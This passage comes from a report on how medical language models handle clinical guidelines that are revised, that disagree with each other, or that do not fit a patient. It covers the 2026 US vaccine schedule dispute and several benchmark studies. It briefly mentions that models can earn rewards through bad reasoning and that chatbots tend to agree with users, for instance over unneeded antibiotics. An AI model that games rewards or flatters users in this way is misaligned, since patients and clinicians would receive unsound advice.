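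| MedQA (licensing exam) | 73.2% | 74.7% | 80.1% |
| MIMIC-CDM-FI (abdominal emergencies) | 81.6% | 82.5% | 85.2% |
| ER-Reason (emergency department records) | 25.7% | 27.4% | 28.7% |
| Average | 53.3% | 54.1% | 58.8% |

The researchers chose their training recipe partly by its results on MedCaseReasoning and MedQA, so the gains of 3 to 4 points on the other two tests are probably a fairer measure of its effect. On MedCaseReasoning, training corrected 133 wrong answers but also made 55 right answers wrong.

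Two physicians compared the explanations of MedGuideX-9B and GPT-5 (August 2025) on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. Across 160 judgements, they preferred MedGuideX 93 times and GPT-5 28 times, and saw no difference in 39. MedGuideX's biggest advantage was in completeness (36 to 3), while the two were almost even on clarity. But GPT-5 had the higher average score on the four tests (65.3%).

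None of the four tests measures whether a model follows current guidelines. They consist mainly of diagnosis and exam questions, so the results show that practice with guideline rules can improve clinical reasoning in general. The source documents came from a collection that other researchers assembled for a medical model in 2023, and some of the rules have probably changed since. When a recommendation is revised, developers could in principle rewrite its program and generate new questions, but Shen and colleagues did not test this.

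### Med-PRM: scoring each step

A model rewarded only for its final answer can earn the reward with bad reasoning. A process reward model is a separate model that scores each step of the reasoning. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) introduces one that checks the steps against medical documents.

The researchers started with about 11,700 medical questions and had a language model write 16 step-by-step solutions to each. Software then retrieved relevant passages from four collections: clinical guidelines, textbooks, a clinical reference work and material on rare diseases. Gemini 2.0 Flash read the passages and the correct answer, then marked each step of the selected solutions as right or wrong. The marking cost about $20 in total. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict these marks without seeing the correct answer.

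A solution is only as good as its worst step:

solution score = lowest score of any step

To answer a new question, a model writes up to 64 solutions and Med-PRM scores them. The software can choose the solution with the highest score, or add up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and choose the answer with the highest total. Suppose three solutions reach answer A, with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and two reach answer B, with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. A majority vote would choose A, and so would taking the highest-scoring solution, but adding the scores favours B by 1.5 to 1.2.

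These are the MedQA results for three small answering models:

| Answering model | Average single solution | Majority of 64 | Highest total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8% | 74.9% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on solutions that Med-PRM scored highly | 67.2% | 75.0% | 79.2% |
| Meerkat-8B, a medical model | 66.7% | 76.0% | 80.4% |

Having the original Llama write 64 solutions and taking a vote added 6.1 points, and using Med-PRM's scores added another 3.4. Fine-tuning on the highly scored solutions made the average solution slightly worse. Med-PRM therefore helped mainly in choosing among answers, and did much less to improve the answering model's reasoning. Across seven medical tests, this system averaged 73.5%, compared with 71.1% for MedS3, an earlier process reward model.

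Gemini's marks agreed fairly well with human judgement. A physician and two senior medical students assessed 180 steps from six questions. On the harder questions, Gemini's marks had a correlation of 0.71 with their verdicts. Two versions of the usual automatic method, which treats a step as good if solutions that continue from it reach the correct answer, had correlations of at most 0.34.

One question, about a woman with an overactive thyroid, double vision and bulging eyes, shows why the usual method does badly. The solution correctly links her eye symptoms to thyroid disease, then wrongly blames overactive nerves instead of a build-up of material in the eye sockets. The usual method gave the correct early steps low marks because almost none of the continuations reached the right answer. Gemini, given a passage on thyroid eye disease, marked only the later steps as wrong.

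The benefit of rewarding a model's reasoning steps depends on how well those steps are checked. Shen and colleagues added a step reward to MedGuideX's reinforcement learning, using a model to reward reasoning that agreed with a retrieved recommendation. The average score was 56.2%, compared with 58.8% when only the answer was rewarded. *Beyond Outcome Verification* reports better results on a narrower task, assessing whether flaws in medical studies could bias their findings. It used fixed rules to check the steps, and F1 was 6.5% higher than with rewards for the outcome alone. Few clinical decisions are simple enough for fixed rules to check every step.

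Guidelines were only one of Med-PRM's four sources. Yun and colleagues tested it on exam questions and diagnoses but included no cases built around revised guidance. If the library contained an old edition of a guideline, Med-PRM might well give high scores to outdated advice.

### Training or supplying the text

Updating guidelines takes much less work when the model is supplied with the text than when it has to be retrained. Maintainers can replace a document in a retrieval library in minutes. Training MedGuideX-9B took about 49 hours on eight graphics cards, which is affordable, but developers would also have to write and check new questions and then retest the whole model for damage. For NCCN's lung cancer guideline, they would have to repeat this every two or three months. Retrieval takes more computation per question, because the model has to process the extra text. Med-PRM takes still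 more if the model writes 64 solutions.

Neither approach reliably removes old advice. Fine-tuning makes the new answer more likely, but the RSV example shows that the model can still give the old one when the question changes. Supplying the current guideline also leaves the old advice in the model's parameters.

When a model is given the guideline text, a doctor can open the cited passage and check its edition and conditions, whereas an answer that relies on training comes with no record of which document shaped it. MedGuideX's programs could provide part of that record if developers kept them, with dates, alongside the model. But anyone with a correct and current program could run it on the patient's facts, as MedDEx does, instead of relying on the model to have learned the rule.

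A model trained on this year's drug threshold could also easily keep applying it after the next revision. Wu and colleagues found this kind of error with news. They taught a model that the temperature at a Los Angeles baseball game on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees Fahrenheit. Asked about the same date in 2030, it still answered 103. When they changed the dates in their news questions, each of the five models correctly declined to answer no more than 10% of the time.

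The training studies may make retrieval look weaker than it is. Shen and colleagues gave the model three passages of at most 700 characters each, selected by word matching. Most of their questions also did not depend on a particular guideline. In Bergamaschi and colleagues' test, where the questions did depend on the source, giving Gemini 3.8 Flash the correct document cut its failures by more than half.

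It therefore makes sense to train models on lasting skills and to supply changeable details when the model is used. Doses and thresholds may change when a guideline is revised, but comparing similar patients, checking every condition and working out a cancer's stage remain useful. The two approaches can also work together, as retrieval and preference training did in the DriftMedQA experiments. Developers who train specific recommendations into a model should keep a dated list of them, so they know which answers to retest when a guideline changes.

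## Choosing between guidelines that disagree

A dated list of recommendations helps developers when a new edition replaces an old one, but it helps less when two current guidelines disagree. Medical bodies may give different advice, whether they are in the same country or different ones. Guidelines for two diseases can also conflict when a patient has both.

Guidelines often disagree. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, cite a review that sorted recommendations on preventing heart disease into 124 groups by subject and found them consistent in only 44 groups (35%).

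Following the latest guideline is a good rule when a body has revised its own advice, but it doesn't settle any of these disagreements. Xie and Du cite two Chinese guidelines from 2023 that contradict each other on whether patients with moderately reduced kidney function should take the diabetes drug empagliflozin. A British doctor has no reason to adopt an American cutoff for statins just because the American guideline is newer. And if a patient has both kidney disease and low blood pressure, the guidelines' publication dates don't show which problem is more urgent.

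### The split over American childhood vaccines

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, has published a childhood vaccine schedule every year since 1995. Until recently, a panel of outside experts called the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) reviewed the evidence and voted on each recommendation, and the CDC's director decided whether to adopt it. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for children's doctors, worked with the CDC for decades so that doctors had a single schedule.

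This arrangement broke down in 2025. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of ACIP in June and appointed replacements. In December, President Trump ordered a comparison of the US childhood vaccine schedule with those of other rich countries. On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director approved a new schedule that federal officials had drawn up without the usual ACIP process. Under it, the CDC recommends vaccinating all children against 11 diseases, down from 17.

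The 11 are measles, mumps, rubella, diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough, polio, Hib, pneumococcal disease, human papillomavirus (HPV) and chickenpox. For the others, the CDC recommended vaccination only for children at high risk, or left it to "shared clinical decision-making", in which a clinician and the parents decide for each child. With a routine recommendation, the default is to vaccinate.

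A model would need to get some details right that the totals don't show. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026) points out that the new schedule did not remove any vaccine entirely. It moved protection against RSV from the "all children" category to the high-risk one, but the same infants were still supposed to receive it. The HPV vaccine stayed on the routine list, but with one dose instead of two or three.

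The AAP published its own schedule three weeks later and kept the broader recommendations. AJMC's *AAP Breaks With CDC, Maintains Broader 2026 Childhood and Adolescent Vaccine Schedule* (2026) gives the total as 17 diseases in one place and 18 in another. The CDC's 11 plus the seven the article lists as downgraded (RSV, rotavirus, influenza, hepatitis A, hepatitis B, COVID-19 and meningococcal disease) make 18. Twelve other national health organisations and 28 states endorsed the AAP's schedule.

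### The reasons on each side

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the CDC, based its argument mainly on other countries' practice and on public trust. According to its *Fact Sheet*, the United States recommended more childhood vaccine doses than any comparable nation in 2024, and countries without vaccine mandates had vaccination rates as high as countries with mandates. Trust in American public health had fallen from 72% to 40% in four years. HHS also wanted more placebo-controlled trials. It argued that parents and doctors should decide when officials cannot clearly define who will benefit, and said that insurers would continue to cover every vaccine.

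The AAP said it based its schedule on vaccine safety data, vaccine effectiveness and the pattern of disease in the United States. Its supporters objected that federal officials had presented no new data on the downgraded vaccines and had copied countries with different populations and health systems. Anders Hviid, of Denmark's own public health institute, agreed. "Public health is not one size fits all," he said, as quoted in Truthout's *Judge Blocks CDC Childhood Vaccine Changes Made by RFK Jr Panel Picks*.

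The Congressional Research Service found several gaps in the HHS assessment behind the new schedule. HHS did not clearly explain how it had chosen the comparison countries. The assessment contained little about how much disease the vaccines prevent in the United States, and no direct evidence that weaker recommendations would make parents more willing to vaccinate. In many cases HHS cited a lack of placebo-controlled trials as a reason to downgrade a vaccine, although giving children only a placebo is often unethical when an effective vaccine exists.

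HHS has a stronger case for the HPV vaccine. It says recent studies have shown that one dose is as effective as two, a claim researchers can check. The AAP still recommends two doses, starting between ages 9 and 12.

Rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children, shows why the same evidence can lead to different vaccine schedules. Danish officials found that the virus put more than a thousand children in hospital each year but killed only about one every five years. They left the vaccine out of the national programme because the programme is meant to prevent death and lasting harm. Finland, Norway and Sweden had a similar amount of disease but gave more weight to preventing hospital stays, so they recommend the vaccine for all children.

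Scaled to the American population, Denmark's figures would come to about 57,000 hospital stays and 11 deaths a year. Before the vaccine arrived in 2006, the United States had 55,000 to 70,000 hospital stays and 20 to 60 deaths a year. The comparison is rough, especially for deaths, but it suggests that American children were about as likely as Danish children to need hospital care and more likely to die. So even an American panel that cared only about preventing deaths might not reach Denmark's conclusion.

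### What the courts and the White House did next

The AAP and other medical groups sued the government. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 ACIP members and the votes of the new panel. Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, found that the government had probably broken the law by bypassing ACIP and by replacing its members without the usual screening. The ruling is preliminary and concerns procedure, so it doesn't determine which schedule is medically better.

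The CDC's schedule went back to the May 2025 version, according to the Congressional Research Service. That date is ambiguous for COVID-19, because on 27 May Kennedy ordered the CDC to narrow its advice. In a statement included in the American College of Physicians' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026), the groups that sued said the ruling also overturned that order.

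The president then issued two executive orders. The May order called the HHS assessment a "guiding resource" for the government. The August order, the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), declared the same 11 diseases to be the core list and called for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots once they are available in the country. *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), a summary from the health policy organisation KFF, concludes that the August order is unlikely to have an immediate or sweeping effect, because courts have blocked similar actions and states increasingly set their own policies.

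An appeals court heard the government's appeal on 6 October. Raymond (2026) reported in Reuters's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that the government contested only the block on the 13 appointments, not the suspension of the January schedule. The judges questioned whether the lower court had justified blocking the members. ACIP had not met since March. A coalition of states is pursuing a separate challenge in California, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*.

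As a result, a parent who asks whether a two-month-old needs the rotavirus vaccine could get any of these answers from an official or professional source:

| Source | Status in October 2026 | Rotavirus vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| CDC schedule, 2025 | In force again | All infants |
| CDC schedule, January 2026 | Suspended | Shared decision |
| AAP schedule, January 2026 | Current AAP advice | All infants |
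| Executive order, August 2026 | Presidential policy | Shared decision |
| Danish programme | Denmark only | Not included |

A model that followed the latest document would choose the executive order, while one that followed the CDC's latest schedule would choose a suspended schedule. The CDC schedule in force is the oldest of the American documents.

### How a model could get the schedule wrong

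No published study appears to have tested how chatbots' answers changed after the split, but earlier evidence suggests where they might fail. A model whose training data ended in February 2026 could have learned that the CDC recommends 11 vaccines for all children, but not that a court suspended the change. Retrieval might not correct this, because HHS's fact sheet announcing the schedule has a review date of 5 January 2026 and does not mention the suspension. A model could therefore cite a genuine government page for advice no longer in force. A retrieval system would need to record each document's legal status as well as its date.

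A model could also misreport what a category means. For example, it would be wrong to say "The CDC stopped recommending the rotavirus vaccine" even when describing the January schedule, which left the decision to parents and clinicians. This error understates a recommendation, the opposite of presenting a weak one as an instruction.

A useful test would ask a model the same question with different dates and states in the prompt. It would check whether the model names the organization whose advice it gives, correctly identifies the schedule in force, and mentions the disagreement when it affects the child. The test should also include vaccines on which the schedules agree, such as polio, because a model that reported controversy about every vaccine would also mislead parents.

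### When two guidelines apply to one patient

Most guidelines cover one disease, but many patients have several (multimorbidity). The treatment for one disease can make another worse. For example, anti-inflammatory painkillers ease arthritis, but they can damage the kidneys and worsen heart failure.

Xie and Du studied this problem with SGLT2 inhibitors, such as empagliflozin. These drugs lower blood sugar by making the kidneys pass more sugar into the urine, and they also protect the heart and kidneys. Water leaves with the sugar, so blood pressure tends to fall. One recommendation in their collection favours an SGLT2 inhibitor for patients with type 2 diabetes and moderately reduced kidney function. Another rules the drug out for patients whose low blood pressure causes symptoms. Both make sense, but a clinician cannot follow both for a patient with all three conditions.

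Specialists also look out for different harms. Diabetes guidelines typically recommend stopping the SGLT2 inhibitor if acids called ketones build up in the blood, while heart guidelines focus mainly on low blood pressure. Kidney guidelines treat an early, reversible dip in kidney function as expected. If potassium rises too high, they recommend adjusting the patient's other drugs instead of stopping the SGLT2 inhibitor. A model given only one of these guidelines could therefore miss a reason to stop the drug, or recommend stopping it because of a change that a kidney specialist would expect.

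Guidelines sometimes differ because one leaves out a treatment that another recommends. The heart guidelines recommend four types of drug for heart failure, including a beta-blocker. The kidney guidelines emphasise three and do not explicitly require a beta-blocker. A patient with heart failure and kidney disease may need all four, and a model that treated the shorter list as complete would leave out the beta-blocker.

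### Turning recommendations into logic

To find such clashes automatically, Xie and Du combined a language model with a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. They used 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors and kept the recommendations about drugs that state both a group of patients and an action. Software put similar recommendations together, and DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from 2025, then translated them in three steps:

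1. **Standardise the terms.** The model matches each disease, drug and test to a code in a standard medical dictionary, so that two names for one drug count as the same thing.
2. **Write conditions that a program can check.** "Has type 2 diabetes" becomes a true-or-false condition. A kidney threshold becomes a numerical one, such as eGFR < 45, where eGFR measures how well the kidneys filter blood and lower is worse.
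3. **Build the rule.** The model joins the conditions and attaches an action from a fixed list, such as recommend, consider, avoid or contraindicate.

Every recommendation then has the form "if C, then A", where C describes the patients and A is the action. When two rules have incompatible actions, the solver compares their conditions. In the blood pressure example, it asks:

- Could one patient meet both sets of conditions? Yes.
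- Must everyone who meets the first set also meet the second? No.
- Must everyone who meets the second set also meet the first? No.

The two groups therefore overlap without either containing the other, which Xie and Du call a local conflict. If no patient could meet both sets of conditions, there would be no conflict, however opposed the actions were. The solver sorts conflicts by how the groups relate:

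| Type | How the groups relate | Example | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | They partly overlap | Recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor for diabetes with kidney disease; rule it out for symptomatic low blood pressure | 2,442 |
| Implication | One contains the other | Avoid metformin below an eGFR of 45; rule it out below 30 | 115 |
| Intrinsic | They are the same | Continue an SGLT2 inhibitor below an eGFR of 15; stop it below 15 | 37 |

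Local conflicts make up 94% of these pairs, though the paper's abstract gives 90.6%. Xie and Du conclude that guidelines written for single diseases are structurally inadequate for patients with several. The problem is real, but the count overstates it. The solver counts pairs of rules, so 50 recommendations for a drug and 50 warnings against it could produce 2,500 conflicts. Many of these would be ordinary contraindications, which doctors already treat as overriding a general recommendation. The metformin example isn't really a contradiction either, because it is reasonable to warn more firmly against a drug for patients with worse kidney function. The 37 intrinsic conflicts better indicate how often the guidelines directly contradict each other.

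### How well the method found conflicts

Xie and Du tested the system on 226 pairs of rules, 97 of which were conflicts, and compared it with language models working alone:

| System | Share of conflicts found | Share of its reported conflicts that were real | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 8.2% | 72.7% | 0.148 |
| Qwen-Max (2025) | 9.3% | 75.0% | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 14.4% | 50.0% | 0.224 |
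| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 18.6% | 75.0% | 0.298 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with the solver | 89.8% | 82.6% | 0.861 |

The two DeepSeek rows are the most informative comparison because they use the same model. DeepSeek found 8 of the 97 conflicts alone and about 87 with the solver. As in Lu and colleagues' experiments with decision trees, the model did much better when a conventional program applied the rules. The models working alone also did worse when the researchers put unrelated rules in the prompt (up to eight), as a search tool might.

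However, the test favours the solver. Xie and Du built it from their own system's output and had clinical experts correct the mistakes, so it may lack conflicts that the system missed. It also uses the solver's definition of a conflict, so a language model that treated a recommendation and a contraindication as compatible parts of normal care would score badly, even though many doctors would treat them the same way. All four models are from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

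The method is weakest at translating guidelines into rules. One expert checked 565 rules and judged 80.1% fully correct. More than half of the errors were rules that lacked a condition given only by the guideline's context, such as a section heading limiting the advice to type 2 diabetes. Such a rule covers too many patients and can create false conflicts. The model also sometimes turned "should be considered" into a firm recommendation. Much the same errors occur when retrieval software splits a guideline into passages.

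Despite the paper's title, the system detects conflicts but does not resolve them. It can report that a patient with diabetes, kidney disease and low blood pressure falls under two incompatible rules. Someone still has to decide whether to treat the low blood pressure first, try a lower dose or choose another drug.

### What a model should do when sources disagree

The simplest policy a hospital or developer can choose is a fixed order of authorities, such as the ranking of German, European and American guidelines in a study of head and neck cancer. The model only has to recognise who issued each document and whether it is in force. Its advice is predictable and easy to audit, but the model also passes on any failure by the authority ranked first. A system that ranked the CDC first would have changed its advice on the rotavirus vaccine twice in early 2026, though no new evidence about rotavirus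 prompted either change. It would have recommended the vaccine for all infants until 5 January, left it to a shared decision for ten weeks, and gone back to recommending it on 16 March.

Following local rules means using the guidance that applies where the patient receives care. This works well when guidelines differ because of local conditions, such as Denmark's low number of rotavirus deaths. It is also necessary for some practical questions. American laws refer to the CDC's schedule to determine what insurers must cover and which vaccines pharmacists may give, while states decide which vaccines children need to attend school. Kennedy has also warned doctors that the federal vaccine injury law does not protect recommendations outside the CDC's list.

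To apply local rules, a model needs the patient's location and the current policy there, and people often don't say where they are. In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, models named American, British and WHO guidelines most reliably, so a model that answers without the location may well default to one of these. The responsible authority can also make a bad decision, and a model that always followed local rules would then give worse advice.

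A model can show the disagreement and leave the choice to the clinician or patient. The reference service epocrates did this two days after the August order. Its article *New executive order sets federal childhood vaccine recommendations* (2026) told clinicians that the AAP recommends routine vaccination for several vaccines, but the federal framework uses risk-based or shared decisions for them. A model that does the same has to report both positions accurately, including their legal status and the reasons behind them.

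The main risk of mentioning a disagreement between guidelines is that the two positions look equally well supported when they are not. Confused readers may also give up on following either one. The AAP warned that confusion over the vaccine schedules could lead parents to delay or skip vaccines. And if only about a third of the recommendation groups in heart disease prevention are consistent, a model that mentioned every difference would be doing so constantly. It makes more sense to mention a disagreement only when it would change the patient's care.

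Weighing the evidence directly is the most demanding option for a model, because it would have to do the work of a guideline panel. Panels take months to do this and publish their reasoning. A model could do it in minutes, but nobody would have reviewed the result, and the answer might change with the wording of the question. Wang and Chen found that GPT-5 was weak on questions where no good evidence exists, which is another reason for caution.

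Evidence can also settle only part of the disagreement. It could show whether one dose of HPV vaccine protects as well as two, but not whether preventing hospital stays is reason enough to vaccinate every infant against rotavirus, a question on which the Nordic countries differ.

The best policy therefore depends on why the sources disagree. For routine care, current local guidance is a sensible default, provided the model names it and mentions any respected body whose advice would lead to different treatment. The model can add a summary of the evidence if the dispute is about facts, and should explain what each side is trying to achieve if it is about values, so that a parent can see why Danish and Finnish children get different vaccines.

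None of these rankings helps when a patient has several diseases, because the kidney guideline and the warning about low blood pressure may both be correct and current. A model has to identify that both apply, show the clinician which recommendations conflict, and prompt for information that would help to decide, such as how low the blood pressure is and which other drugs could be lowering it.

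## When good care departs from the guideline

A guideline can be current and undisputed and still give the wrong advice for a particular patient. Sometimes a second guideline contains the necessary warning, as with SGLT2 inhibitors and low blood pressure. Often no document does, and the clinician has to spot the problem from the patient's circumstances. A justified departure is a decision not to follow a guideline for a reason that holds up on clinical review. The main reasons are:

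| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| The patient is unlike those studied | A frail 90-year-old has four illnesses, and the trials enrolled younger people with one |
| A contraindication | A patient who needs help with breathing is vomiting blood, which makes a tight mask dangerous |
| The patient's own aims | Someone would rather be at home than gain a few months from chemotherapy |
| Treatment burden | A patient who already misses doses would have to take three more tablets a day |
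| Weak evidence | The advice rests on expert opinion, and this patient is likely to suffer side effects |
| Lack of resources | The clinic cannot run the recommended test |
| Newer evidence | A trial published after the last edition found that the treatment doesn't work |

Some of these cases follow the guideline, but a scorer who reads only the headline recommendation would count them as failures. Under a weak recommendation, the clinician is already supposed to decide with the patient, so a clinician who accepts a patient's refusal is following the guideline. Many guidelines also list contraindications, and withholding the treatment from a patient who has one follows the guideline too.

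Health services have had to decide which reasons for departing from a guideline to accept. Scotland let general practices exclude patients from their quality scores, and *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* lists the official grounds, which include terminal illness, extreme frailty, allergy, intolerance of a drug, refusal, a second condition that makes the treatment inappropriate, and the lack of a service. The list has no category for a doctor who thinks the evidence is weak or out of date. That is understandable, because an administrator can check an allergy much more easily than a doctor's opinion about a trial.

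### How often the reasons hold up

Doctors' recorded reasons for departing from a guideline are usually good. Persell and colleagues at Northwestern University in Chicago had reviewers assess the medical exceptions that physicians entered in electronic records, and they judged about 94% appropriate, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*. Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* reports that the reviews also exposed some misconceptions, and that the researchers warned the results might differ where money was at stake. Evidence from England, where practices were paid for meeting targets, is somewhat reassuring. Doran and colleagues analysed 8,105 practices and found that few of them excluded patients to hide missed targets, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *exception reporting improves pay performance benefits*.

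But many departures have no recorded reason, and these look worse. Arts (2016), in *Improving medical decision making*, found that Dutch general practitioners often did not follow their guideline on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Some patients got too much treatment and others too little. The thesis also classified the reasons doctors give for departing on purpose. A later trial, *Effects of a computerised guideline support tool on child healthcare professionals’ response*, cites that work to support its finding that some departures are valid. Once its researchers allowed for valid reasons, they found higher adherence to a guideline on suspected child abuse than earlier studies had suggested.

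Ignorance and habit explain some other departures from guidelines. *Healthcare providers’ adherence to breast cancer guidelines in Europe* reports median adherence of 58% for treatment and lists poor knowledge and limited skills among the causes of departures. In pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, clinicians without decision software completed less than half of the relevant guideline steps, according to *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance*. *Clinicians' and Patients' Experiences and Perceptions on the Prevention and Management*, a review of research on infected surgical wounds, describes both good and bad reasons for departures. Some staff deliberately ignored outdated hospital guidelines, and others did not know which guidelines applied.

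A survey of Dutch general practitioners, *Perceived barriers to guideline adherence*, asked what stopped them from following 16 recommendations. These are the average shares who named each barrier:

| Barrier | Share of doctors |
|---|---|
| The recommendation does not suit their patients | 25.2% |
| Habit or lack of motivation | 16.9% |
| Lack of evidence | 12.2% |
| Not knowing the recommendation | 9.0% |

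A barrier to following a guideline may sound legitimate when it isn't. In the same survey, 76% of the doctors named patients' preferences as an obstacle to following a recommendation that mild conjunctivitis usually needs no antibiotics in the first three days. Respecting a patient's aims is good care, but giving in to a patient's expectation of an antibiotic that is unlikely to help is not. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users could easily make the same mistake.

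Kaul and Khurshid cite research suggesting that physicians may follow guidelines less closely when they treat their own relatives. They think this may reflect more personal care. It could equally reflect informality, since a doctor treating a brother may skip steps they would take with a stranger.

A departure from the guideline seems to deserve more trust when the clinician writes down a reason that somebody else can check. The same rule would suit a model. It should follow the guideline by default, and when it recommends something else, it should state which guideline recommendation it is departing from, the fact about the patient that justifies this, and the evidence for its advice.

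### The Kenyan vignette study

The case for keeping models close to guidelines is strongest where clinicians have little experience or support. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared the mid-2025 versions of GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma with 51 Kenyan clinicians on 507 vignettes written by nurses. Six family physicians, working in pairs, rated the answers from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) without being told their source.

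| Quality rated | Clinicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25 to 4.72 |
| No critical omissions | 2.58 | 4.16 to 4.68 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29 to 4.68 |
| No irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25 to 4.35 |

These are large differences, but the clinicians and the models had different tasks. The clinicians wrote by hand, as if advising a nurse who already knew the basics, and their typical answer had 100 words. The researchers told the models to act as a professor of primary healthcare and to use local guidelines, and the models' typical answers ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. A clinician who didn't tell a nurse to check a feverish child's breathing rate may have assumed that the nurse would do it anyway, while a model writing an answer up to ten times as long could list every step. In addition, more than half of the clinicians had less than a year's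 experience.

The raters often disagreed. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 for the clinicians' answers, depending on the quality being rated, and was no higher than 0.40 for any model's answers. The researchers had also removed 231 poor or incomplete clinician answers from the original pool before drawing the sample, which favoured the clinicians.

Mwaniki and colleagues say the clinicians' lower scores may partly reflect sensible allowance for limited resources. That may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. The Kenyan doctors who rated the answers scored local suitability separately and gave the clinicians 4.33 for it, well above the clinicians' score for following guidelines. They also judged the clinicians' advice more likely to do harm. A fairer test would give clinicians and models the same instructions and word limit, then ask reviewers whether each departure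 from the guideline was justified.

### Advice that fits the guideline but not the patient

A study of breathing support in intensive care is better suited to finding cases where a model follows the guideline and doctors still object. High-flow oxygen reaches the patient through soft tubes in the nose, while non-invasive ventilation pushes air in through a mask. Either may spare the patient a breathing tube. European and American guidelines recommend the mask for some conditions, such as a flare-up of chronic lung disease that has made the blood acidic, and high-flow oxygen for many patients whose main problem is low oxygen.

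Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, built a system with two parts. A statistical model trained on hospital records estimated each patient's risk of needing a breathing tube under either treatment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, then compared the resulting suggestion with the patient's notes and a summary of the guidelines, and made the final recommendation. Three critical care physicians reviewed 20 cases:

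| Finding | Cases out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The recommendation fitted the guidelines | 19 |
| The physicians agreed with it overall | 13 |
| The explanation omitted important clinical information | 6 |
| The explanation contained a clinically significant error | 3 |

The physicians therefore disagreed with at least six recommendations that fitted the guidelines. The researchers describe this as a critical limitation of relying on guidelines alone. It may be, but the model's own errors could account for much of the disagreement. In the paper's text, the researchers count 11 cases with an error or omission, although their separate tallies add up to nine at most. Either number could cover all seven cases in which the physicians disagreed, but the paper doesn't report how many of those seven contained an error.

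Some of the objections concerned contraindications to the mask that Claude had missed, such as right-sided heart failure, vomiting blood or confusion. The researchers had not designed the prompt to catch these and planned for clinicians to check for them at the bedside, because a patient's current mental state, for example, may not be in the record yet. A recommendation could therefore match the summary Claude received but still be unsafe for the patient. This is a failure to supply or find a relevant fact, which better inputs could fix.

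In other cases either treatment was acceptable, and the three physicians disagreed with each other. One agreed with 17 of the recommendations, another with 14 and the third with 15. A model cannot match every doctor when the doctors disagree, so a mismatch in these cases doesn't show that the model was wrong.

Guideline and judgement really conflict only when the complete guideline recommends the mask, the model has all the facts, no listed contraindication applies, and experienced physicians still agree on something else. The study doesn't show how many of the 20 cases were like this. The 65% figure also doesn't estimate how often doctors would accept the system's advice on an ordinary ward, because the researchers deliberately chose varied cases, including some in which Claude and the statistical model disagreed. With only 20 cases, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere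 from about 43% to 82%.

### Comparisons with tumour boards

A tumour board is a meeting of specialists who agree on treatment for individual cancer patients. Its decisions are useful for studying departures from guidelines because the board usually knows the guideline and sometimes chooses a different treatment.

Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, took 30 patients who had undergone surgery for cancer of the pancreas, stomach or bowel at a German hospital. A surgical oncologist worked out what the German guideline in force at the time recommended for each one. GPT-5.4 Thinking, from March 2026, had the guidelines available and answered each case three times, and the researchers took the majority answer. The model and the board each followed the guideline fully in 21 cases:

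| | Board followed the guideline | Board departed |
|---|---|---|
| Model followed the guideline | 17 | 4 |
| Model departed | 4 | 5 |

The model departed from the guideline in five of the nine cases where the board did, and in four of the other 21. Krollmann and colleagues suggest that both had trouble with the same complex or discretionary cases. That is plausible, but about three departures would overlap by chance if the two sets were unrelated. With numbers this small, the association is not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, P = 0.08).

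Another possible explanation for the five shared departures is that the reference answer, which came from one surgeon's reading of the guideline, was wrong. Of the 14 individual answers that differed from the reference in a major way, six concerned a choice between chemotherapy and monitoring that the guideline left optional, so they were hardly departures from the guideline. The model also lacked information the board may have had, since the case summaries reported other illnesses for only nine of the 30 patients.

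Two larger studies compared models with tumor boards. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (Palzer, Genchev and colleagues, 2026) used 100 German cases, half bile duct and half liver cell cancer. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues, 2026) used 300 cases from a hospital in Ankara.

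| Cancer | Model | Guideline in the prompt | Same type of treatment as the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bile duct | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | No | 80% |
| Bile duct | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | No | 56% |
| Liver cell | GPT-5.4 | No | 66% |
| Liver cell | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 38% |
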